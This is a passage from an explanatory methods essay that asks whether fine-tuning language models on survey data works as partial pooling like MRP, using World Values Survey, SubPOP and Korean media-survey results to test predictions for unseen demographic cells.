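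Another test used 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs with different respondents. Fine-tuning reduced the distance on these questions by 39% to 42% compared with the best alternative method. The test covered only the 22 training groups, but it avoids the problem of shared respondents that affects the Singapore study.

SubPOP is in some ways a much harder test than the Singapore one, but it can't confirm the Singapore result because none of its groups combines two characteristics. Suh and colleagues list "intersections of demographic identities" among the questions their work leaves open.

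### Countries left out of training

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same wave of the World Values Survey as Tan and colleagues, but predicted the answer distributions of whole countries. They fine-tuned seven models on 150 questions and 46 countries. For testing, they held out 17 other countries, eight of them in Africa, and about 60 questions on political participation and political systems.

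Because they kept back countries and questions separately, their results show which of the two is harder to do without. They scored each prediction by its similarity to the real distribution, on a scale where 1 means identical. These are the results for one of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.65 | 0.88 |
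| Training countries, new questions | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The model predicted answers from unfamiliar countries well when the question was familiar. It did clearly worse on unfamiliar questions, whether or not the country was familiar. Cao and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar questions are harder than unfamiliar countries for all their models, but their results support this only for the four models descended from Llama. For the three based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, unfamiliar questions were about as easy as familiar ones, and sometimes easier.

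No respondent from Kenya or Zimbabwe contributed to a training label, so these tests are also free of the overlap in the Singapore study. As in that study, though, the models' general training text may have included descriptions of the survey's results.

### Three kinds of unseen

Researchers don't always distinguish these cases, even though what a multilevel model could do differs greatly between them. For example, *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) uses the single term "generation" for tests with "different questions and/or different respondent backgrounds".

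| What is unseen | Example | Where it was tested | What MRP could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new question | Guns, for a model trained on other topics | Suh and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | Nothing, unless a statistician picks a similar question |
| A new level of a known characteristic | Kenya, for a model trained on other countries | Suh and colleagues; Cao and colleagues | The general level of agreement, and facts about the new group |
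| A new combination of known characteristics | Muslims aged 55 to 64, for a model trained on both margins | Tan and colleagues | The effects of both characteristics, estimated from the survey |

MRP estimates its intercept and effects from answers to the question being predicted, so it cannot estimate them for a new question that nobody has answered. A statistician could borrow the effects from an older question on a similar subject, but someone would have to read both questions to see that they are similar and to notice if one is worded in the opposite direction. A language model already takes the question's text as input.

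*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes a test of this kind that divides 21 World Values Survey questions into a training set and a test set, with people from the same 12 countries in both. The test set includes the questions on whether homosexuality and wife-beating are justifiable. Tan and colleagues had trained their models on 50 groups' answers to both questions.

Some evidence suggests that a language model's ability to read the question is the hardest part of it to replace. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (Suh, Moon and Chang, 2025) predicted individual people's answers with a much smaller neural network that learned only from the respondents' characteristics and the options they had chosen, without the wording of the questions. The network matched or beat fine-tuned language models both at filling in a person's missing answers and at predicting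 the answers of new people. For new questions, it also needed a language model's representation of the text. The network is not a multilevel model and it predicted individuals rather than cells, but the results suggest that text adds little once enough people have answered a question.

**A new level of a known characteristic.** People in other groups have answered the question, but nobody in the new group has, as in the earlier example of a survey without any Muslims. A multilevel model then has only the estimate for an average group and any facts about the new group that the statistician adds, unless the levels have a natural order. In that case, the model can also extend a trend, for instance by estimating the answers of very conservative people from the differences between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

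Age in SubPOP is an extreme case, because every age group was missing from the fine-tuning data. Without outside information, a multilevel model would give all age groups the same estimate. A language model can also use whatever its general training text contains about the old and the young, or about Kenya. It has a real advantage if it predicts such groups better than a multilevel model that uses only the survey, although the multilevel model might do as well if a statistician added good information about the groups.

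An unseen group can be **a new combination of known characteristics**. MRP was built to handle this kind of empty cell, where only the cell's own deviation is missing. All 48 Singapore test cells are of this kind.

The 50 training groups could supply everything except an estimate of how far cells that cross age with religion tend to deviate from the sum of their separate effects. Some of the groups cross sex with religion, so a statistician could measure the deviations in those cells. But none crosses age with religion, and those deviations might be larger or smaller. The statistician could instead fit the model to individual responses, leaving out one test cell at a time, and estimate the typical deviation from the remaining combinations of age and religion.

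## Deciding whether fine-tuning is a form of partial pooling

A multilevel model estimates the value of an empty cell by borrowing information from cells that share its characteristics. Fine-tuning a language model does almost the same thing, at least while it changes the weights only slightly. In that case, one formula describes how both methods use data from the seen cells to predict an unseen one. The methods differ in the formula's inputs, especially in where the similarities between cells come from.

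### What a small change in the weights does

Let f(x) be a language model's numerical output for a prompt x, such as the score for option 4 when the prompt names Muslims aged 55 to 64. Each weight has a gradient at that prompt, which is how fast f(x) rises as the weight increases. If training moves the weights only a little, the new output is approximately

f(x) ≈ start(x) + sum over all weights of (gradient × change in weight)

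where start(x) is the output before fine-tuning. This approximation is called linearisation.

Training on one prompt also changes the model's output for others, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. The neural tangent kernel measures the strength of this effect between two prompts. It is calculated by multiplying their gradients weight by weight and adding up the products. The result is large when changes to the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, and zero when no weight affects both outputs, so it serves as a measure of similarity between prompts.

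Suppose that training minimises the squared error on the seen cells plus a penalty, λ times the squared distance of the weights from their starting values. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proved that a very wide neural network then makes the same predictions as a standard statistical method, kernel ridge regression. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to fine-tuning. For an unseen cell, the formula is:

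prediction = start + k(K + λI)⁻¹(y − start)

The first "start" is the original output for the unseen cell. The term y − start contains the *residuals*, which are the survey answers minus the original outputs for the seen cells. K is the table of similarities among the seen cells, k lists the unseen cell's similarity to each of them, and adding λI increases each cell's similarity to itself by λ. Hu and colleagues assumed that the original outputs were close to zero, which is not true of a language model. Applying their result to the residuals instead of the raw answers makes that assumption unnecessary.

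Conventional fine-tuning has no such penalty. Researchers usually keep the weights near their starting values by stopping early, as Tan and colleagues did with a single pass at a low learning rate. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) derives the corresponding formula for training that stops at a given time, which has the same structure but shrinks the residuals slightly differently.

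Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared stopping early with adding a penalty in linear regression. They matched each stopping time t with a penalty of 1/t and proved that the expected squared error from early stopping is at most 1.69 times the error from the penalty. When the stopping time and the penalty are both chosen to minimize this error, the ratio is at most 1.22.

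The closest published link between fine-tuning and multilevel models is in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018). The paper explains that, in a linear model, stopping training early gives exactly the Bayesian estimate under a normal prior centred on the starting weights. The method it studies learns good starting weights from many related tasks, much as a multilevel model learns an overall average from many groups. Ordinary fine-tuning instead starts from weights learned from general text.

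None of these papers discusses survey cells. The comparison with MRP that follows is an inference from their formulas, not a published result.

### One example, two methods

Suppose a survey has answers from Muslims aged 25 to 34 and from Buddhists aged 55 to 64, but none from Muslims aged 55 to 64. Before fine-tuning, the language model's output is 1 too low for both seen cells. Each cell has a similarity of 1 to itself. The seen cells have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and 0.5 to the unseen cell, and λ is 0.5.

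The formula first gives each seen cell a coefficient. The two coefficients are equal here because the cells are in the same position, and each must satisfy

(1 + 0.5) × a + 0.2 × a = 1

so a is 1/1.7, or 0.588. Multiplying the coefficients by the similarities gives the changes in output:

- each seen cell: 1 × 0.588 + 0.2 × 0.588 = 0.71
- the unseen cell: 0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × 0.588 = 0.59

The output for older Muslims moves 83% as far as the outputs for the seen cells, although no older Muslim answered the survey. If the residuals had been 1 and −1, the two corrections would have cancelled and the output for older Muslims would not have moved.

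In a multilevel model, the similarity of two cells is the total variance of the terms they share. Suppose the variances are 0.2 for the intercept, 0.3 for age effects, 0.3 for religion effects and 0.2 for cell deviations. The two seen cells share only the intercept, so their similarity is 0.2. Each seen cell shares the intercept and either the age or the religion effect with older Muslims, so its similarity to them is 0.5. Each cell shares all four terms with itself, which gives a similarity of 1.

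These are the numbers from the fine-tuning example, and the sampling variance of a seen cell takes the place of λ. If that variance is 0.5 and both seen cells come out 1 above what the model expected, its estimate for older Muslims rises by 0.59. (For one cell with known margins, the formula reduces to the shrinkage weight.)

So within this approximation, fine-tuning is a form of partial pooling. It would improve predictions for many unseen cells even if the model had learned nothing about how age and religion combine. Persona prompts for the same question differ by only a few words, so their similarities could be well above 0.5. If every similarity between different cells were 0.9, the unseen cell would move 95% as far as the seen ones. In Singapore, the gain in accuracy on the test cells was 93% of the gain on the training groups. These figures are close, but accuracy does not measure movement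 directly, so they are only suggestive evidence of pooling.

### How the inputs differ

A multilevel model sets an unseen cell's own deviation to zero, whereas a language model starts with a separate output for every cell. If its general training text contained something peculiar to an unseen cell, such as older Muslims, the starting output may reflect it, and fine-tuning adds a correction. But a mistake peculiar to older Muslims also survives fine-tuning, because the seen cells contain no evidence of it. Fine-tuning therefore pools the language model's errors across groups instead of pooling the groups' opinions as a multilevel model does. It works well if the language model is wrong about similar groups in similar ways.

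A multilevel model estimates from the survey how much age and religion matter for each question. Suppose other cells show that religion effects have a variance of 0.6 and age effects a variance of zero. Older Muslims then have a similarity of 0.8 to younger Muslims and 0.2 to older Buddhists. If younger Muslims have a residual of 1 and older Buddhists a residual of −1, the estimate for older Muslims rises by 0.46. In the linear approximation of fine-tuning, the similarities come entirely from the starting weights, so the survey can't change them. If both were fixed at 0.5, the two residuals would cancel and the estimate would stay the same.

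Similarities learned from general text can also be an advantage. Suh and colleagues compared predictions for six levels of education, only two of which were in their training data. Among real respondents, people with similar levels of education gave similar answers. The original model's predictions did not show this pattern, but the fine-tuned model's did, even for the four levels it had not trained on. A multilevel model could have reproduced the pattern for those four levels only if a statistician had given it the order of the levels.

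A multilevel model estimates a separate set of variances, and so a separate amount of pooling, for each question. Fine-tuning uses one learning rate and one stopping point for all questions. Tan and colleagues chose theirs after informal comparisons with higher learning rates. Disagreement between groups varies a lot across their 214 questions. They scored it from 0, when all the groups in a stratum have the same modal answer, to 1, when the groups are spread evenly over the options. Questions on religious values averaged 0.318, and questions on trust and social ties averaged 0.084. A single setting is likely to pull predictions for an unseen cell too close to the other groups on religion, or to keep too much noise on trust.

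The Singapore training data had one example per group and question, regardless of group size, so the 111 Hindus counted as much as the 525 Buddhists. A multilevel model would give the Buddhists more weight. In the example with residuals of 1 and −1, suppose the first cell had ten times as many respondents as the second, with sampling variances of 0.1 and 1. The multilevel estimate for the unseen cell would rise by 0.21, while fine-tuning with equal weights would still leave the model's prediction for that cell unchanged.

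Tan and colleagues trained one set of weights on all their questions together, so an error on one question can change the output on another. This improves predictions for an unseen cell if the questions are related, for example if the model underestimates how conservative Muslims are on several moral issues. It makes predictions worse if the prompts are similar in some irrelevant way, such as sharing an answer scale. Statisticians usually fit MRP to one question at a time, but *Multivariate MRP* (2025) pools across questions and finds that fully separate regressions do very badly at estimating how answers to different questions are related.

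Training on the full distribution of answers, as Suh and colleagues did, preserves information about unseen groups that is lost when a model is trained only on each group's most common answer. Suppose 52% of one seen group and 10% of another agree with a statement. An unseen group halfway between them would have 31% agreement, so its most common answer would be "disagree". But the most common answers in the two seen groups are "agree" and "disagree", which alone give no basis for predicting one over the other.

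In the first example, the multilevel model would estimate the rise as 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.84, and so a 95% range from −1.1 to 2.2. Fine-tuning gives only the 0.59. Researchers cannot recover the range by training many copies of a network and measuring how much their predictions vary. Lee and colleagues show that, when training adjusts all the weights, this variation does not generally match the uncertainty of any Bayesian model. The probabilities that a language model assigns to the answer options don't supply the range either, because at best they estimate how opinion divides within the group, not how wrong that estimate might be.

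### When the approximation fails

The formula requires the output to change roughly linearly with the weights and the gradients to stay roughly the same during training. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested both conditions in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They used 14 language tasks and trained RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million weights, on 16 or 64 examples per answer category.

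Eight of the 14 tasks consistently met both conditions. On one test of whether a text is positive or negative, with 16 examples per category, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel formula 88.3%. On a test of sorting questions by type, fine-tuning reached 80.3% and the formula only 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the prompt for that test, which was only a colon, gave the model too little information about the task. Their threshold for linearity was generous, since the linearised model had to achieve only half the improvement from fine-tuning.

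Their theory predicts that the formula will work when a model can already do the task fairly well, because training then needs to change little. That condition is more plausible for SEA-LION, which had the best starting accuracy of the small models in the Singapore experiment, than for Sailor2, which had the worst and doubled it with fine-tuning.

Three technical details also matter:

- Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA leaves the similarities almost unchanged, but only if its small matrices are large enough and the training method is plain gradient descent.
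- Many researchers train with a method called Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. It needs a different measure of similarity, which is valid only early in training.
- Language models learn by raising the probability of the right answer, not by reducing squared error. Linearisation can still hold, but the exact formula does not.

More recent work is fairly encouraging. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) relies on the same approximation and cites experiments that support it for pretrained language models. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA and varied the penalty for moving away from the starting weights. On one task, a penalty of 10 cut the distance the weights moved from 2.52 to 0.34, while accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. This suggests that a model can learn a task well while staying close to its starting weights. But the penalty did not make training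 fully linear. The gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the linearised model's fell only from 2.79 to 2.30, and weaker penalties sometimes widened it.

If the weights move far, the gradients change, and so do the similarities between prompts. Training could then make prompts more similar when their groups give similar answers in the survey. That would bring fine-tuning closer to a multilevel model, since both would learn from the survey which characteristics matter. But the formula would no longer predict how far the estimate for an unseen cell moves.

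Researchers could test the approximation on the Singapore models by calculating the similarities from the starting weights, using the formula to predict the outputs for the 48 test cells, and comparing those predictions with the fine-tuned models' outputs. Tan and colleagues used a low learning rate and a single pass through the training data, which makes agreement more likely but not certain.

### Training on the differences between groups

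Researchers can also build pooling into the training itself. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao observe that ordinary fine-tuning mostly reproduces the training data. If so, a researcher who already has the data gains little from the model. The three researchers aimed to produce estimates closer to the truth than the training data.

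They took 20 questions from each of five large surveys, drew a random sample of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents for training, and treated the answers in the full survey as the truth. They first used ordinary fine-tuning on each group's distribution of answers. Then they took pairs of groups that differed in only one characteristic, such as living in a town or in the countryside, and estimated the typical shift in answers from all the pairs with that difference. They applied this shift to one group's predicted distribution and trained the model to give the result for the other group. Only the smaller group's prediction changed in each pair, which roughly imitates how a multilevel model moves the estimates for cells with less data further.

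This table gives the average distance from the full survey's answers, where lower is better:

| Source of the estimate | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample, with no model | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Both stages | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.113 |

Ordinary fine-tuning was closer to the truth than the training sample for about half to two-thirds of groups, depending on the survey. Using both stages raised this to 94% to 99%. In two cases from the European Social Survey, the method also stayed accurate for groups missing from the sample. Huang, Li and Shao calculate that it matched the accuracy of a larger sample with 53% to 69% less data.

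A model can be more accurate than its training data if pooling related groups removes more sampling error than it adds bias. Kim traces this idea of borrowing strength to Stein's paradox, the finding that shrinking estimates of three or more averages toward a common value lowers their total expected squared error, even if the averages are unrelated.

Ordinary partial pooling can produce savings of the same size without a language model. In the earlier example of the older Muslims, which used invented numbers, the margins added about as much information as 46 interviews would. A multilevel estimate from 35 respondents would therefore be about as accurate as a direct estimate from 81, a saving of 57%.

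The method's theory is also close to MRP's. Huang, Li and Shao prove that shifts carry over exactly from one group to another if each characteristic multiplies the share choosing each option by its own factor, before the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no question, taking logarithms turns this into the multilevel model's sum of effects with every cell deviation set to zero. Suppose 50% of younger non-Muslims agree with a statement, 38% of older non-Muslims and 31% of younger Muslims. Being older then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 0.61, and applying that factor to younger Muslims gives 21% for older Muslims, as in the multilevel example.

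Where interactions exist, the second stage will pull a group toward an opinion it does not hold. Shifts from one population also may not apply to another. With Qwen3-4B, the second stage reduced the error by 21% on new questions but by only 12% on new countries.

Huang, Li and Shao compared their method with the raw sample, with prompting and with two other kinds of fine-tuning, but not with a multilevel model. Their results are good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning pools too little when the sample is small. They don't show whether a regression on the same 1,000 to 4,000 respondents would have done as well as their method.

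## Scoring a predictor that ignores subgroups

Fine-tuning can make a model more accurate on an unseen cell by teaching it either how Singaporeans in general answer each question or how the people in that cell differ from other Singaporeans. Anyone who wants to know the values of a small group needs those differences, since the survey already provides a national figure.

The simplest way to separate the two is to score a predictor that gives every cell the same answer to a question, and so has no information about differences between cells. This is complete pooling applied to modal answers. Suppose the modal answer is "agree" in eight cells and "disagree" in two. Predicting "agree" for all ten is right 80% of the time. A language model that improves from 50% to 75% on these cells is still less accurate than this predictor.

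This comparison should come before any comparison with a multilevel model, because complete pooling is the baseline: a predictor's score above it is the net benefit of telling cells apart. Tan and colleagues compare their fine-tuned models with the original models and with GPT-4.1, but they do not report the score from predicting the same answer for everybody.

### A lower bound for the Singapore cells

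Their published figures are enough to calculate a minimum. Tan and colleagues call their score for disagreement between groups the *Modal Diversity Score*. For one question and one stratum, they found the share p of groups that had each modal answer, and calculated the entropy of those shares:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p)

They then divided H by log₂ K, where K is the smaller of the number of answer options and the number of groups, so the score runs from 0 (full agreement) to 1.

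One of the most divisive questions asks, on a scale from 1 to 10, how essential it is to democracy that governments tax the rich and subsidise the poor. The modal answer was 7 in six of the twelve sex-by-age cells, and 5, 8 and 10 in two cells each. The entropy is 1.79 out of a maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32, so the score is 0.54. A predictor that answered 7 for everybody would be right in 50% of the cells.

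Entropy limits how small the largest share can be. It is the average of −log₂ p over the groups, and −log₂ p is smallest for the most common modal answer. The average cannot be below the smallest value, so

largest share ≥ 2^(−H) = K^(−score)

For the question about taxing the rich, this lower bound is 29%, but the true figure is 50%. The bound is exact only when all the modal answers that occur are equally common.

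The mean score over all 214 questions is 0.187. The following minimum scores for complete pooling are a calculation from that mean, not a result that Tan and colleagues published:

| Mean diversity score | If every question had ten options | If every question had four options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.187 (reported for all strata) | 65% | 77% |
| 0.3 (if the test cells disagreed much more) | 50% | 66% |

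Using the mean score gives a lower bound because K^(−score) is convex, so its average over questions is at least as high as its value at the average score. The survey mixes scales of different lengths, and 65% is the minimum for any mix with no more than ten options per question. Groups were unanimous on 49 of the 214 questions, and accounting for this raises the two figures in the first row slightly, to 67% and 78%.

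The seven fine-tuned models averaged 62.4% on the test cells, and the best of them, Sailor2, reached 72.0%. Three of the seven scored below 65%, as did GPT-4.1, at 57.4%, and none of the models reached 77%. On the reported mean, giving one answer per question for all of Singapore would probably have matched or beaten most of these models.

If the most common answer to each question is right for at least 65% of test items, and the original models were right on 45%, the models could have gained 20 points or more by learning those answers, without learning anything about groups. Their average gain was 17.4 points.

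Knowledge of specific groups can improve predictions more on some subjects than on others. For questions on trust and social ties, which have a mean score of 0.084, the minimum for complete pooling is 82% with ten options and 89% with four. For questions on religious values, which have a mean of 0.318, the minimum is 48% with ten options and 64% with four. If fine-tuning taught the models about differences between groups, their advantage over giving every group the same answer should be largest on religion.

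### How much weight the bound can bear

The mean of 0.187 covers all ten strata, including the seven that supplied the training groups. Groups in the three test strata may disagree more. With ten options per question, a mean above about 0.20 would push the minimum below 62.4%, so the margin is small in the worst case. With four options, the mean would have to exceed 0.34 to do so. Strata with few groups also distort the average in a direction that is hard to predict. The two sexes, for example, can only score 0 or 1 on a question, since they either agree or disagree.

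The bound also favors complete pooling in two ways. First, it takes the most common answer from the same cells it scores, whereas a fair test would take it from the training groups. The two answers will usually match because the same respondents contributed to both sets of labels, but they could differ where two modal answers are nearly equally common. Second, the bound allows a different answer for each stratum, and a single answer for all 48 test cells might score slightly worse.

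Against this, entropy tends to understate the largest share. Tan and colleagues list the modal answers of the twelve sex and age cells for three highly divisive questions:

| Question | Guaranteed by entropy | Actual score of the best single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Taxing the rich to subsidise the poor | 29% | 50% |
| Attending religious services | 29% | 42% |
| Worry about a war involving Singapore | 53% | 67% |

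Even on questions chosen to illustrate conflict, one answer would be right for about half of the cells.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be too small for any predictor to use. Questions about science and technology have the second-highest diversity score of the twelve subjects. But Tan and colleagues compared full answer distributions and found that groups differed on these questions by an average of only 5% of the scale's length, compared with 15% for religious values. Two groups with almost identical opinions can have different modal answers if two options are nearly tied.

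A researcher with the survey data could easily compute an exact figure without training a model. For each question, they would predict the most common modal answer among the 50 training groups, then score these predictions on the 10,177 test items.

### Signs in the fine-tuned models

Several results from the Singapore experiment are what we would expect if the models had mainly learned general answers. For example, their accuracy on seen and unseen groups differed by only 1.5 points after training.

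Averaged over the seven models, accuracy rose in all 48 test cells, by 12.6 points (people aged 16 to 24 without a religion) to 22.6 points (Indian Hindus). Learning the common answers would raise accuracy everywhere. Final accuracy was highest for people aged 25 to 34 without a religion (68.4%) and Chinese of the same age (67.7%). It was lowest for Malays aged 55 to 64 (55.2%) and Muslims of that age (55.8%). Predictions that lean toward the national majority would produce this ranking, although the modal answers of small cells are also noisier and so harder to predict.

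The models also learned to give usable answers. Before fine-tuning, Sailor2 gave no valid number for any of the 98 groups when asked how often they used a mobile phone or the internet, but after fine-tuning it gave one for every group. Still, the drop in refusals and invalid answers would explain less than one point of the 17.4-point improvement, even if every one that disappeared had become a correct answer.

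None of these signs is conclusive, because a model that had learned both the general answers and the differences between groups could show all of them. Testing whether a model has learned the differences requires a score that measures them separately from the general answers.

### Measuring differences between groups

Such scores exist for a different set of World Values Survey data. Using an earlier study's design, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues tested language models in *Population Fidelity* (2026) on four questions, about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. They sorted respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into as many as 687 cells, defined by country, survey wave, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. They then compared each cell's real distribution of answers with the model's, using three measures:

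- *Accuracy* is one minus the average distance between the predicted and real distributions, as a share of the scale. It has nothing to do with the percentage of correct modal answers, so "closeness" is a clearer name.
- *Adaptability* compares the amount of variation. It divides the typical distance between two cells in the model's predictions by the typical distance between two cells in the survey, so 1 means the right amount.
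- *Structure* is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. It is high if the cells that differ most in the survey also differ most in the predictions.

Da Silva and colleagues show why closeness is not enough with an invented population of three equal groups, whose average answers are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Prediction | Closeness | Amount of variation | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
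| The same distribution for all three groups | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| The right order, with exaggerated differences | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1 |
| The distributions of two groups exchanged | 0.93 | 1 | −0.5 |

All three predictions match the overall population perfectly and score equally well on closeness. Only the other two measures show that one prediction has no differences between groups and that another assigns the differences to the wrong groups.

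Da Silva and colleagues included the baseline that the Singapore experiment lacks. They averaged the real distributions of all cells and used this "survey center" as the prediction for every cell. Its closeness was between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It matched or beat the language models in 157 of 164 combinations of model version, question and method of obtaining answers. The median model's error was 56% larger than the baseline's. The baseline uses data from the cells it is scored on, but leaving out the cell being predicted changed its closeness by less than 0.0003.

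The median structure score was only 0.06, so the models mostly failed to reproduce the resemblances between groups. Of 52 combinations involving models without extra fine-tuning, 43 showed too little variation between cells. The other nine showed too much, and the correlation with the real pattern exceeded 0.1 in only one of them.

One exception was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on religious attendance, with a combined score (the geometric mean of the three measures) of 0.726. No model that gave full answers, as Terra did, had a closeness score above 0.833 on that question, so Terra's structure score must have been at least 0.45. Its predictions contained real information about which groups differ, but other errors left them less close to the real answers than the survey center was.

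The Singapore models may also contain some correct information about groups, even if complete pooling, which predicts one answer for everybody, would score higher. Scoring below complete pooling would show only that the models' accuracy is not, on its own, evidence of such information.

Da Silva and colleagues also fine-tuned six models toward Germany and toward Mexico, using one target answer per question for the whole country. None of the four test questions was in the training data. These were the average effects within each target country, except for the amount of variation, which is the median score before and after training (1 is best):

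| Measure | Mexican training | German training |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the country's average distribution | +0.038 | −0.084 |
| Amount of variation | 0.62 to 0.42 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Structure | −0.004 | 0.000 |
| Combined score | −0.010 | −0.021 |

Training on Mexican data moved predictions toward the average Mexican answer but did not improve predictions of how groups of Mexicans differ. Training on German data did not improve even the predictions of the average. The Mexican result shows that a model can get closer to a population's overall answers while its predictions of group differences stay poor or get worse. It does not show that the same thing happened in Singapore, where the training examples named groups and gave each group's answers separately.

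### A lookup table as a competitor

A slightly more complex baseline uses demographic characteristics without a statistical model. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) built a *demographic lookup*, which predicts that a person will give the most common answer among people with the same characteristics. If fewer than 20 people share them, it uses the most common answer in a broader group, such as everyone in the same country, and finally in the whole sample. For a cell with no respondents, the lookup can therefore reduce to complete pooling.

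They filled in the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half. The data were ten questions from the American General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. Four language models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Meta's Llama family, received each person's characteristics and predicted the same answers. These are the percentages of individual answers predicted correctly:

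| Predictor | United States | 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Language models asked for one answer | 49.6% to 58.7% | 17.0% to 24.9% |
| Best language model asked for probabilities | 58.9% | 27.7% |

The best model tied with the lookup on the American questions, but every model did much worse than the lookup on the international ones. Many of the international questions have ten options, which makes an exact match difficult, but giving credit for near misses did not reverse the result. The lookup was off by an average of 1.74 scale points and the best language model by 1.83.

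These percentages are not comparable with the Singapore ones, because people in the same cell disagree, which makes an individual's answer much harder to predict than the cell's modal answer. Chen and colleagues also tested only prompted models, which had not trained on the survey, whereas the lookup used half of it. Their result supports only the narrower claim that persona prompts alone predicted no better than a table anyone with the survey data can make. It is still an open question whether fine-tuning changes that.

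They also found that the models' answers depended too heavily on the characteristics in the prompt. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The share of real respondents with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. A model can therefore respond strongly to the group named in a prompt and still be wrong about that group.

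This seems to conflict with the finding that most models show too little variation between cells, but the two studies used different questions and measures. A characteristic also explains a larger share of the variation when a model gives nearly the same answer for everyone within a group, even if the gaps between groups are no larger than in reality.

### Swapping the group's name

The best evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than general answers comes from the American SubPOP experiment. Suh and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions were from one education group's real answers, first with that group named in the prompt and then with each of five other education groups named instead. If a model ignored the label, all six distances would be the same.

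The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B's predictions fitted a group better when the prompt named that group or one with similar education, and worse as the gap in education widened. A predictor that gives everybody the same answer could not produce this pattern. The original model did not show it, but the fine-tuned model did, even for the four groups it had not trained on.

The scores by political ideology support the same conclusion. Before training, the model's error was 0.057 higher for very conservative people than for moderates, and 0.051 higher for very liberal people. After training, these gaps had shrunk to 0.013 and 0.017. If the model had learned only what the average American thinks, we would expect its predictions to remain clearly worse for both groups than for moderates.

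The ordering of education groups alone does not show how much of the improvement depends on the label. Fine-tuning reduced the average distance from 0.173 to 0.106, a gain of 0.067. Suppose that naming a wrong group raised the distance from 0.106 to 0.115. The right label would then account for 0.009 of the gain, or 13%. If a wrong label raised it to 0.140 instead, the right one would account for about half. The same ordering could appear in both cases.

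The model had plenty of room for general learning, because before training it was hardly better than a predictor that gives every answer option an equal share, which had a distance of 0.178. The label may also have a larger effect in this test than on ordinary survey questions, because earlier researchers chose the test questions for strong disagreement between groups.

The result may not carry over to other models and populations. When da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about two billion weights on the SubPOP data and tested it on their international cells, its combined score fell in six of eight comparisons, and its median structure score fell from 0.055 to 0.032. The test involved only one model, and it was hard because the training data covered only American groups.

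The result also doesn't establish that the Singapore models use their personas in the same way. Suh and colleagues used nearly seven times as many training examples, a learning rate 200 times as high, and full answer distributions. A model trained as lightly as the Singapore models could have learned little beyond the common answers.

Researchers could just as easily swap labels in Singapore, scoring each fine-tuned model on the 48 test cells with the correct persona, with another cell's persona, and with a prompt that mentions only "a typical Singaporean". If average accuracy stayed near 62% without any characteristics in the prompt, the persona would be adding almost nothing. If it fell to 50%, the characteristics would account for about 12 points, and researchers would still need to test whether a multilevel model could have gained those points from the same survey.

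## Comparing with a multilevel model on the same held-out cells

A predictor that beats complete pooling captures some of the differences between cells. A multilevel model can do that too, using the effects of age, religion and other characteristics. To find out whether a language model adds anything beyond a multilevel model, researchers have to give both the same survey answers and score them on the same held-out cells. Kim did this with language models that were prompted but not fine-tuned. A German study did something similar with fine-tuned models, but compared them with ordinary classifiers instead of a multilevel model.

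### A tournament on Korean media use

Kim used the 2024 wave of the Korea Media Panel Survey, in which 8,675 people reported which media they use. The main comparison covered six yes-or-no items: streaming video, YouTube, social networks, messaging apps, the metaverse and paid content subscriptions. The task was to estimate the share of users in each of fourteen cells, made by crossing sex with seven age bands.

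Kim treated the full survey's figure for each cell as the truth and gave the estimators samples of only 50, 100, 200, 400 or 800 respondents. For each size, Kim drew 200 samples and ran all ten estimators on every sample, so that differences between samples could not favor any estimator. In the test on unseen cells, Kim removed each of the fourteen cells in turn and scored the estimators' predictions for it.

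Before running the tournament, Kim registered its design and a rule for declaring a winner. One estimator beats another only if its error is lower in at least 97.5% of the samples, and the difference matters only if it averages at least one percentage point.

The language models were Gemini, from Google, and EXAONE, from the Korean company LG. Each had answered the survey as about 8,000 invented Koreans, who formed a "synthetic panel". Kim also tested a corrected version of each panel. To make the correction, Kim measured the panel's error in the cells with real respondents, fitted a straight line relating that error to age, and subtracted the line's value for the unseen cell's age from the panel's figure for that cell.

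This table gives the average error on unseen cells, in percentage points. The synthetic panel is EXAONE's:

| Estimator | 50 respondents | 200 respondents | 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
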